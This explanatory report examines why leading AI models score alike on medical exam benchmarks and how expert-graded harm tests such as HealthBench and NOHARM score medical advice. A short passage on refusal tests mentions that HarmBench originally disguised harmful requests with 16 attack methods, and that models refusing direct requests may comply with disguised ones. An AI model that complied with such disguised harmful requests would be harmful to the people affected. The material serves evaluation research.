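# Expert-graded safety tests as a way to tell leading AI models apart

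## Why leading models now score alike, and what expert-graded harm tests are

In an expert-graded harm test, people who work in a field judge how much harm an AI model's answers to questions from that field could do. The most developed of these tests are in medicine, and much of their appeal there is that exam scores barely help anyone choose between the leading models, which all get about 95% of medical exam questions right. Hospitals face this problem when they pick an AI model for their doctors, as do regulators when they decide which models may advise patients. These choices affect many people, since *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that over 40 million people a day take health questions to ChatGPT.

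### Near the top of the scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The usual benchmark for medicine is MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes a *MedQA* leaderboard. On April 16, 2026, OpenAI's o1 led with 96.52% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was tenth with 95.88%, a gap of about 13 questions on a set of 2,000.

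The order within the top group also makes little sense as a ranking of ability. o1 is from 2024 and ranks 88th on the same company's table for a harder science test. GPT 5 Mini came within half a point of o1, though it costs a sixtieth as much for input text.

That science test is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard ranked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tenth at 93.18%, a difference of four or five questions. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, recorded 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

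Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest anyone has reached. Vals AI has stopped running both benchmarks on new models for this reason, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its composite index on September 4. The pattern is general, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes tests that saturated within months, though their makers expected them to stay hard for years.

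Saturation affects only the highest-scoring models, though. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models from six companies on four medical benchmarks, and MedQA scores ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%. Across the four benchmarks, the smaller models trailed their larger counterparts by 8.7 points. A hospital whose privacy rules keep patient records inside the building may have to run a small model on its own hardware, and exam questions still help distinguish between the models it can use.

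How a tester runs the exam can affect a model's score by more than the gaps between the leading models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% on Vals AI's MedQA table but at least 67.5% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study of fourteen models. Part of the difference may arise because Vals AI's version includes copies of the questions with racial stereotypes added. The software that extracts the chosen letter from a model's reply may also contribute. Vals AI had to check some of one model's answers by hand because the model kept leaving the letter out.

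Leading models score alike partly because they have become alike. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best models from four companies were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard that uses human votes to rate models on a chess-style scale. By the standard chess formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes.

But the multiple-choice format also hides differences between models. When Nananukul and Kejriwal asked the same questions without the answer choices, which patients don't provide, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models built for medicine had the largest drops.

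The questions are also public. MedQA came out in 2020, so its questions and answers may be in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for it by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed one question in four. This measure is rough, since a capable model might infer a question from distinctive choices. But accuracy held up on the questions the models could not reconstruct, so memorization is probably not the main source of the high scores.

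Testers usually guard against contamination with a held-out set of test cases, which they keep private so that developers cannot train models on them. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of held-out test cases in its index, to 40%, in the same update that removed GPQA Diamond.

### Knowledge, refusal and harm

Take one topic, opioid painkillers, and three ways of testing a model on it.

A knowledge question might be "Which drug reverses an opioid overdose?", with four drugs to choose from. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. MedQA and GPQA Diamond work this way.

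A refusal test checks whether a model declines harmful requests, such as how to slip someone a fatal dose without anyone noticing. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, the main measure is the share of replies that follow OpenAI's own safety policies. The test uses difficult conversations modelled on real use, with the filters that normally surround the model switched off. OpenAI also tracks how often the model refuses harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Refusal tests also saturate, and OpenAI introduced its current set because models had come to do too well on the older one.

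An expert-graded harm test starts from a request that no model should refuse. For example, a woman writes that her husband took his pain tablets with several drinks and is now hard to wake, and asks whether to let him sleep it off. The model answers in its own words, and the answer is graded on what could happen to the husband if she followed it. Experts either judge this directly or write the criteria that someone else applies.

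A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It could name the antidote and refuse to help the poisoner, yet still tell the woman to let her husband sleep. That mistake would not show up in a knowledge score or a refusal score. Grading answers against a developer's policy is also a poor way to detect it, because medically bad advice may not break any rule.

Refusal tests and harm tests overlap somewhat. In some of its tests against users who try to trick the model, OpenAI grades a reply by how much it could really help with the harmful request, which is a judgment about consequences. The medical tests differ because doctors make the judgment and the person asking means no harm.

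### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Most of these tests rely on a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. A rubric may cover one case or many. In one invented case, a parent writes that a two-year-old swallowed one of her grandfather's heart tablets half an hour ago and seems fine, and asks whether it is safe to wait until morning. Physicians have written three criteria, and three models have answered.

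| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to call a poison centre or emergency services now | +7 | met | met | not met |
| Asks for the name and strength of the tablet | +3 | met | not met | met |
| Advises making the child vomit | −5 | not met | met | not met |
| **Points earned** | | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| **Score** | | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the answer meets, divided by the positive points available, in this case 7 + 3 = 10. Answer B earns 7 points and loses 5, so it scores 2/10, or 0.2. An answer that only recommended vomiting would score −0.5.

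Answer B contains an error of commission because it recommends something that could harm the patient, while Answer C contains an error of omission because it fails to recommend something the patient needs. C scores higher, even though following it would leave a child who may have swallowed a dangerous dose at home. Many doctors would probably rank B above C. The rubric's weights are medical judgments, and a small change in them can change the order of the models. If the vomiting advice were weighted −3 instead of −5, B would score 0.4 and overtake C.

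Someone also has to decide whether each answer meets each criterion. A test with 5,000 conversations and about ten criteria for each requires about 50,000 decisions. At half a minute each, these would take a physician over 400 hours for every model tested. Simple text matching can't replace this grading because a correct free-text answer can take many forms, as Nananukul and Kejriwal point out.

Testers use an automated grader, a language model that applies the experts' rubric in place of a human expert. It receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and returns "met" or "not met" for each. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) cautions that in a field like healthcare, experts still need to oversee the grading.

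### HealthBench and NOHARM

The most widely used test of this design is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench* article, it has 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional, with 48,562 criteria from a group of 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. Each criterion belongs to one of five qualities, whose shares are listed in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* documentation for a free software version of the test: completeness 39%, accuracy 33%, awareness of context 16%, communication 8% and following instructions 4%. HealthBench is a harm test only in a loose sense, because a model loses points for dangerous advice but can also lose them for a reply that is too technical for the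 reader, and both affect the same score. The conversations and criteria are all public, so the test has no held-out set.

NOHARM, another medical test, stays closer to harm itself: physicians rate how much each possible recommendation in a case could hurt the patient.

A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations with clinicians. OpenAI's September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports six models' scores on both this test and GPQA Diamond.

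| Model | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 56.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 60.9% |

The six models' scores span 3.4 points on the science questions and 11.3 on the health conversations. The ranking also changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash is second on GPQA Diamond and last on HealthBench Professional, while Claude Fable 5 goes from last to second. HealthBench Professional appears to be what the hospital was looking for, a test that spreads the leading models out and on which they can still improve. Whether the hospital should trust it depends on three further questions.

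A wider spread in scores can come from better measurement or from more noise. On September 22 OpenAI revised the HealthBench values in Astra's system card because it had run the evaluations with a wrong setting, so the 63.4% in the earlier announcement is best treated as provisional. Claude Opus 5 wrote some of the answers behind Claude Fable 5.1's score, because it replaced Fable 5.1 whenever that model's provider refused a request. The grader was GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model.

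Harm tests can also fail to separate models. Inspect Evals ran 250 HealthBench conversations in December 2025 and got 0.505 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.502 for the newer GPT-5.1, with a standard error of about 0.02 on each. This is stagnation rather than saturation, and arguably worse, because the test no longer separates top models even though half the scale is unused. In OpenAI's original paper, o3 scored 0.60. Inspect Evals used a different grader and a smaller sample, and either might explain the gap of almost ten points, which is about as large as the whole spread in the table above.

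MedQA used to tell models apart, and expert-graded tests may also stop doing so. HealthBench is public, and the company that made it sells some of the models it ranks. If developers train models to satisfy the rubrics, the leading models' scores may rise and converge without their advice getting any safer.

Inspect Evals lists a result from the original HealthBench paper in which physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13, while the models of April 2025 scored 0.49. Unaided doctors may really give much worse written advice than chatbots, or the rubrics may give points for thoroughness that a doctor's short reply lacks and a patient may not need. A hospital would have to know which is true before paying more for a model that scores five points higher.

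## Surveys of benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Many tests besides MedQA and GPQA Diamond no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the top five models on each of 60 text benchmarks, including these two, and found high or very high saturation on 29 of them, 14 of which were in the very high group.

To find benchmarks that developers use, the researchers reviewed 61 reports that major developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. Of the 190 benchmarks mentioned, the researchers kept those that were used in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a good public leaderboard. They then added some to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Most of the 60 cover general knowledge, language, mathematics or programming. Only a few come close to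 measuring medical harm. HEAD-QA, like MedQA, consists of medical exam questions, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and AIR-Bench checks replies against risks named in regulations and company policies.

The study distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models also score alike but are not yet near the ceiling. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended. The leading models had similar scores on this set of grid puzzles until an advance in model design separated them again.

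The 29 benchmarks, however, are the ones where the top scores cluster, whether or not the models have mastered the task. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so the researchers use the best score to date as a stand-in, and by that standard the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a general test with regularly refreshed questions, has one of the highest saturation values in the study even though its best models score about 79%.

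### How the index works

Akhtar and colleagues calculate a saturation index between 0 and 1 from results such as a top score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90% on a 400-item test.

1. They replace the number of items, n, with a smaller effective size, n to the power 0.5. Here 400 items count as 20.
2. They estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores, meaning how much the gap would typically vary by chance. It is √(0.92 × 0.08/20 + 0.90 × 0.10/20), or about 0.090.
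3. They divide the gap by that error to get R. Here R = 0.02/0.090, or about 0.22.
4. The index is exp(−R²), which here is about 0.95. It is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error.

The study labels saturation very low when the index is below 0.01, low below 0.3, moderate below 0.7, high below 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above. The example falls in the very high category.

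Counting all 400 items, with the same models and the same test, lowers the standard error to 0.020, raises R to 0.99, and lowers the index to about 0.38, which is only moderate.

The researchers raise the number of items to the power of 0.5 so that the index won't depend too strongly on test length. Some discount is sensible, because leaderboard scores vary for reasons unrelated to which questions are on the test. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has two MedQA scores 24 points apart. But there is no particular reason to choose 0.5, and the discount gets harsher as tests get longer: 100 items count as 10, while 10,000 count as 100.

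The study gives worked figures for five benchmarks. The last column below applies the same formula with every item counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | R | Index, default setting | Index, all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
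| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) |

All five change label when every item counts.

The default setting is very strict. Under the study's significance test, two scores differ significantly only if R is at least 1.96, and no benchmark in the table reaches that value. That includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that the researchers describe as still separating models well. In the 400-item example, the fifth model's score would have to fall to about 68% to differ significantly from a leader's 92%. If all items were counted, a fall to about 88% would be enough.

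The choice of setting greatly affects the index for expert-graded tests, which tend to be short. On HealthBench Professional, the test of 525 conversations with clinicians, the first and fifth of the six models in OpenAI's table scored 63.4% and 56.4%. Under the default setting, the index is 0.79, which classes the test as highly saturated even though it seemed to spread out the leading models. With all 525 conversations counted, the index is below 0.01. The formula assumes answers are either right or wrong, so it fits rubric scores only roughly, but a hospital could still draw opposite conclusions about the test depending on the setting.

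The study's ranking of benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster is more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks. The count is also becoming outdated. In the study's data, the top five models on GPQA Diamond scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, but in September 2026 Vals AI's top ten all scored above 93%. With newer scores, some of the other 31 benchmarks may well count as saturated too.

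### What predicts saturation

The researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to see which were linked to saturation. Age and the number of test items were the most consistently linked.

Older benchmarks are only modestly more likely to be saturated. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend isn't statistically significant on its own, though age stands out when the researchers analyse all the properties together. They suspect that developers who keep optimising against a fixed test gradually remove the differences between their models, but their data can't show this directly.

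Small tests saturate more, partly because of how the index is calculated. It divides the gap between the models' scores by an error that shrinks as the test grows, so a longer test gets a lower index even if the scores are exactly the same. If the 92% and 90% had come from 2,500 items instead of 400, the index would have been 0.88 instead of 0.95. More items do help to tell models apart, but this effect follows from the formula and is not a finding from leaderboard data.

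Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark made no clear difference, and two of them matter for harm tests.

The study found similar saturation among public and private benchmarks, and Akhtar and Reuel's slides list private test sets under "Myth Busting". That label is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Since 29 of the 60 were saturated, there is about a 1 in 15 chance that four benchmarks picked at random would all be unsaturated. Even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, that would have been only weak evidence that privacy helps. Keeping a test private may still limit how far developers can train towards it.

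The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with a fixed set of choices. The two groups were of similar age, which makes the comparison more reliable. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that removing the answer choices from medical exam questions makes them much harder, but harder questions may only delay the point at which the top models' scores cluster. HealthBench's free-text format therefore can't be relied on to keep it useful for telling those models apart.

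Expert authorship looks more promising, since benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. But the crowdsourced benchmarks are mostly older, so it is hard to separate the effect of authorship from the effect of age. Math-500 and GPQA Diamond are also clear counterexamples. The study classes both as expert-written, and Math-500 has an index of 0.92.

Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, and the difference shrank once the researchers considered age. Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after adjusting for age.

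The study's error estimate covers only the variation that comes from having a limited number of items. Expert-graded tests have another source of error, because two graders may score the same reply differently. Akhtar and colleagues say that tests graded by people or language models need their own error estimates. Adding that error would make the leading models harder to tell apart.

They advise benchmark designers to use larger tests, refresh the questions, publish error margins and decide in advance when to retire a test. Refreshing the questions is not enough on its own, since LiveBench does this and still has the highest index in the table.

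### Refusal tests

So few of the 60 are safety tests that the study provides little evidence about whether safety tests avoid saturation. A public database from the Stanford lab AIMS, *measurement db*, collects models' replies to individual test items from 270 benchmarks, 42 of them about safety. It marks as saturated four tests of whether models refuse harmful requests: SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, XSTest and Anthropic Red Team. Each of these four entries has replies from 81 models, taken from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard.

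| Test | Items | What the model receives | How the original version differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Blunt requests involving severe harms such as self-harm and violence | It tested each model under two sets of background instructions; HELM uses none |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests, asked directly | It disguised the requests with 16 methods of attack |
| XSTest | 450 | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, mixed with truly unsafe ones | Two people and GPT-4 graded replies on a four-level scale |
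| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | Messages that people once used to try to provoke harmful replies | It recorded live attacks on 12 versions of Anthropic's own models |

AIMS gives the label only as "Yes" and doesn't state a rule for when it applies. The label could be based on the scores of the top few models or of all 81, and it cannot be compared with Akhtar and colleagues' cut-off of 0.7. It is weaker evidence than their index, even though the index has faults.

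AIMS fitted a Rasch model to 80% of the HarmBench replies and tested it on the rest. This model, a standard tool in exam statistics, gives each AI model one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty, and predicts every reply from the difference between them. Given one safe and one unsafe reply, it rated the safe one as more likely to be safe about 92% of the time. These two numbers therefore account for much of what HarmBench records, although some of that accuracy may come just from certain requests being harder than others. One of the 81 AI models behaved the same way on all 400 items, presumably by refusing every time, so the Rasch model couldn't place it on the scale.

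Saturation here may be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test measures a clear skill well, scores bunched near the top can mean that the models have mastered it. A test made of blunt requests for help with violence has served its purpose once every leading model declines them. But the HarmBench result covers only direct requests, which are the easy version. A model that refuses a direct request may still comply when someone disguises it, and the original 16 attacks were meant to test for this.

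Refusal tests may also be easier to max out than medical harm tests, since a model can get a perfect score on HarmBench by refusing everything. A model has to give good advice to score well on an expert-graded harm test, and advice can vary in quality in many more ways than a refusal can.

### Safety scores and general ability

A safety test can separate models and still be of little use if it only shows which model is more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raised this worry about an earlier generation of models. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see it score higher on a safety benchmark, and report that the model was safer.

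To check how easily this could happen, the researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score. They took the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MedQA, put them on a common scale, and found the single weighted combination along which the models differed most, which captured 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean that the safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as general capability, and the researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

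Many safety benchmarks had high correlations. In the category the researchers called alignment, the correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a language model, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes that is now called Arena. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

That comparison makes MT-Bench look slightly worse than it should, because a score that combines 12 tests contains less noise than any one of them. A combined score that captures 70.8% of the variation has a typical correlation of about 0.84 with the tests that went into it. MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena does not. Whether either is a safety test is also debatable, since both mostly reward answers that people like.

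For anyone choosing among today's leading models, the larger problem is the study's wide range of models, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny model, to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of its time. Over such a range, large models beat small ones at almost everything, so almost any two tests will correlate. The correlation can be much weaker among the top models. Among the six models in OpenAI's table, the rank correlation between GPQA Diamond and HealthBench Professional is only about 0.06. Six models are far too few to settle anything, and noise alone can change the order of models that are close together. Still, a high correlation across all models doesn't rule out real differences in safety among the best ones.

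In medicine, some correlation between safety scores and capability is reasonable, because a model that doesn't know which heart tablets are dangerous to a toddler can't give safe advice about them. A hospital needs to find out whether a harm score adds information beyond the exam score it already has.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they do. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They then grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure, such as bias or refusal, and compared how they ranked the models. Two tests that both measure bias should rank the models similarly, and each should agree less with a test of something else, such as reasoning. The researchers also checked each benchmark for saturation, because a saturated test barely ranks the models and so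 is no use for this comparison.

Safety tests with the same stated aim often ranked models differently. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because "bias" covers many things and two tests may measure different parts of it. In other cases the format of a test mattered more than its subject, and tests with the same kind of task or scoring gave more similar rankings than tests of the same concept did.

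BBQ, a widely used bias test, seems to measure the wrong thing. It asks multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, once with too little information to answer and once with enough. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. This is probably because the questions with enough information test ordinary reading comprehension. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Akhtar and Reuel describe saturation on a test with known flaws like this as the worst case, because people come to believe a question is settled when nobody has properly tested it.

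The pattern in *Safetywashing* still holds for some tests, including BBQ, but not for safety tests in general. If all safety tests simply tracked capability, they would agree with each other much more than they do. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability.

Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human graders or involve more than one exchange with the model, so none of this evidence covers expert-graded harm tests directly. Their results do show that a shared label is poor evidence that two tests measure the same thing. Before a hospital treats two medical harm scores as interchangeable, someone has to run the same models through both tests and see whether the rankings match.

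## The NOHARM test of medical advice

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) scores a model's advice by what could happen to a patient whose doctor followed it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) published the first version of *First, do NOHARM* in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in July 2026. The two versions differ on which systems are safest and on whether a model's advice is always better than no advice. Much of the difference comes from how each version counts errors.

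### From a doctor's question to a test case

The cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies based on the medical record, without seeing the patient. Stanford Health Care had 16,399 of these in a database. The researchers dropped the older ones and those without a specialist's reply, which left 4,356.

Three physicians then read randomly chosen consultations from ten specialties: allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, haematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology. They picked 149 that had enough detail and enough at stake. Physicians rebuilt each case by hand, changing exact ages, lab values and other details that had no bearing on the question, so that nobody could trace it to a patient. Specialists reviewed every case and its recommended answer,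 and a single rejection excluded the case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each specialty.

These cases keep some of the gaps and distractions of real notes, unlike exam questions, which usually contain everything relevant and little else. They also come from a narrow part of medicine, since each involves a doctor who was unsure enough to ask for help with a patient who was well enough to wait for a written reply.

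Each case also has ten altered versions. Specialists chose the alterations from 20 that a language model had proposed, such as an extra item of medical history, picking those that made the case look different without changing the right advice. This brings the total to 1,100 tasks, but they are far from 1,100 independent pieces of evidence, because every group of eleven shares one medical problem. All the models did worse on the altered versions, and the weaker ones lost proportionally more. This matters to hospitals because two doctors will rarely describe the same patient in the same way.

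### Rating every possible action

To grade free-text advice, the researchers needed a list of actions a model might recommend. They asked eight language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for both good and bad recommendations on each case, and got 17,278 suggestions. A physician merged the near-duplicates with the help of two models, leaving 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Each action is specific enough to carry out, for example a named blood test, a drug with its dose or a visit to the emergency department.

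Three physicians then rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. Usually two were specialists in the field and one a general internist, but in some specialties all three were specialists. The 29-member panel produced 12,747 ratings.

The nine-point scale combines two established tools. One is the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which expert panels judge whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The other is the World Health Organization's set of patient safety definitions, which describe how bad a harm is. Raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost. The further a rating is from the midpoint of 5, the more serious the error.

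| Rating | If the model recommends the action | If the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Correct | Severe error of omission |
| 8 | Correct | Moderate error of omission |
| 7 | Correct | Mild error of omission |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain, no harm recorded | No error |
| 3 | Mild error of commission | Correct |
| 2 | Moderate error of commission | Correct |
| 1 | Severe error of commission | Correct |

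An error counts as severe only if all three raters put it in the severe category. Otherwise it drops one level, so an action rated 9, 9 and 8 counts as moderate when a model omits it. This makes the severe category conservative, though the panel's ratings were mostly close together.

### From ratings to a score

The model receives a case with a standard prompt and writes a management plan in its own words. An automated grader based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash picks out each action in the plan and matches it to the list. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reviews the matches. Each action on the list counts as fully addressed, partially addressed or not addressed, and partial matches earn half credit.

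The July version then calculates a severity-weighted F1 score for each answer:

1. Each action gets a weight of 1 if the possible harm is mild, 8 if it is moderate and 24 if it is severe. Uncertain actions get a third of a point.
2. Precision is the weight of the appropriate actions the model recommended, divided by the weight of all the listed actions it recommended. Errors of commission lower it.
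3. Recall is the weight of the appropriate actions the model recommended, divided by the weight of all the appropriate actions on the list. Errors of omission lower it.
4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower one, so a model can't make up for missing advice by never recommending anything wrong.
5. If the answer contains any severe error, its score for the case is zero.

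The test also penalizes length, because a model could otherwise raise its recall by listing as many items as possible. The penalty starts to reduce recall once an answer passes 1,573 characters, or roughly 250 words.

A severe error reduces the score for a case to zero, so a model that makes one in a quarter of cases can't average more than 75%, however good the rest of its advice is.

### The nivolumab case

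One of the public cases concerns a patient who reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. The *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the repository of ARISE, the Stanford and Harvard research network behind NOHARM, includes a sample answer. It describes a severe (grade 3) reaction and recommends an urgent referral to an allergist and no further nivolumab until the allergist agrees.

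The table below uses invented ratings, and three invented actions alongside those two, to show how the scoring works.

| Action | Three ratings | Error if the model gets it wrong | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the next dose until an allergist clears it | 9, 9, 9 | Severe omission | 24 |
| Refer urgently to an allergist | 9, 9, 8 | Moderate omission | 8 |
| Measure tryptase, a blood marker of allergic reactions | 7, 7, 7 | Mild omission | 1 |
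| Start a month of daily steroid tablets | 2, 2, 2 | Moderate commission | 8 |
| Give the next dose on schedule at the usual speed | 1, 1, 1 | Severe commission | 24 |

Suppose one model advises holding the dose, referring the patient and starting the steroids. The first two actions are appropriate and together weigh 32, while all three weigh 40, so the model's precision is 32/40, or 0.80. All the appropriate actions in the case weigh 33, so its recall is 32/33, or 0.97. Its F1 score is 0.88, even though it wrongly recommended the steroids.

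A second model recommends the referral and the tryptase test but doesn't mention the next dose. Nothing it wrote is wrong, so its precision is 1. Its recall is 9/33, or 0.27, which would give an F1 of 0.43. But failing to mention the next dose is a severe omission, so the model scores zero.

NOHARM measures the potential for harm. The second answer could hurt a real patient who gets the next infusion before seeing the allergist, though a nurse or pharmacist might stop the dose first.

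### The results of December 2025

In the first version, Wu and colleagues tested 31 models, which made between 11.8 and 40.1 severe errors per 100 cases. According to the trade news site PPC Land, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the fewest, followed by LiSA 1.0 with 11.9. LiSA, from the medical reference company AMBOSS, is a clinical retrieval tool, meaning a medical AI product that looks up guidelines and articles before it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 13.1 severe errors and GPT-5 made 14.5. Two small OpenAI models made the most, o4 mini with 39.9 and GPT-4o mini with 40.1.

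The top five or six models were statistically tied, so the test was much better at separating good models from bad ones than at ranking the good ones. Its results gave a hospital strong reason to avoid GPT-4o mini but no reason to choose Gemini 2.5 Flash over LiSA.

The first version also had an overall score, and the model with the fewest severe errors didn't have the best one. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) lists LiSA first with 62.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 59.9%, Glass Health (another clinical tool) with 59.0%, and GPT-5 with 58.3%.

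NOHARM results had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA Diamond and 0.64 with the Arena leaderboard. Models that did well on those two tended to do well on NOHARM too, but there were many exceptions.

### The revision of July 2026

The revised study covers 45 general and medical language models and four clinical retrieval tools, and its main results are for 20 recent models and all four tools. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Wu and colleagues compared this with recommending no action, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

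The four clinical tools, LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health, had the lowest error rates. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that LiSA had an F1 score of 86.15% and potential for severe error in 2.9% of cases. Among the general models, the severe-error rate ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to about 24.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Klaus and MacCarthy's *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (2026). The best clinical tool's rate was therefore about a third of the best general model's.

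The study found no statistically significant differences among the four tools. But AMBOSS announced that it had come first, and Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, announced a win for Doximity.

Errors of omission made up more than 80% of severe errors, and the share was higher in weaker models. Nearly every system had better precision than recall, so its recommendations were usually sound but incomplete. This is a problem for hospitals that rely on doctors to check a model's answers, because a doctor may spot a wrong dose but will find it harder to notice a missing test, especially outside their own specialty.

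An answer that recommends nothing fails 37% of cases. It can hardly make an error of commission, so about 37 of the 100 cases must contain at least one action that all three raters considered critical. In the other 63, a model can make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous, which is much rarer. The ranking by severe errors therefore depends mostly on the 37 cases with a critical action. If 80% of GPT-5.5's severe errors were omissions, it missed a critical action in about a fifth of those cases. On the same assumption, Llama 4 Maverick did so in more than half.

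Wu and colleagues also tested set-ups in which a model reviewed its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or one model merged several independent answers. The best combinations all finished with GPT-5.5 and beat the same models working alone. But combining models could make the advice worse, depending on their order and relative strength, so a hospital can't assume that adding a second model as a checker makes its system safer.

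The researchers plotted the best score to date against model release dates. Scores on MedQA and the puzzle test ARC-AGI rose quickly towards their ceilings, while NOHARM scores rose modestly. This suggests NOHARM still has room to measure improvement in general models. It has less room to measure improvement in the clinical tools, whose scores are already tied.

### Comparing the two versions

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
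|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 cases | 100 cases, each with ten altered versions |
| Systems | 31 models | 45 models and 4 clinical tools |
| Main score | An overall score, best 62.3% | Severity-weighted F1, best 86.15% |
| Severe errors | 11.8 to 40.1 per 100 cases | In 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |
| Omissions | 76.6% of all errors | Over 80% of severe errors |
| Doing nothing | Fewer severe errors than some models | More potential for harm than every model |
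| Statistically tied at the top | Five or six models | The four clinical tools |

The worst models went from 40 severe errors per 100 cases in the first version to fewer than 25 in the later one, but this doesn't show an improvement because the figures use different units. The first counts every severe error, and one answer can contain several, while the second counts cases with at least one. Counted by case, the worst result went from 22.2% in the first version, according to ICT&health, to 24.6%. That doesn't show that models got worse, since the set of models tested also changed.

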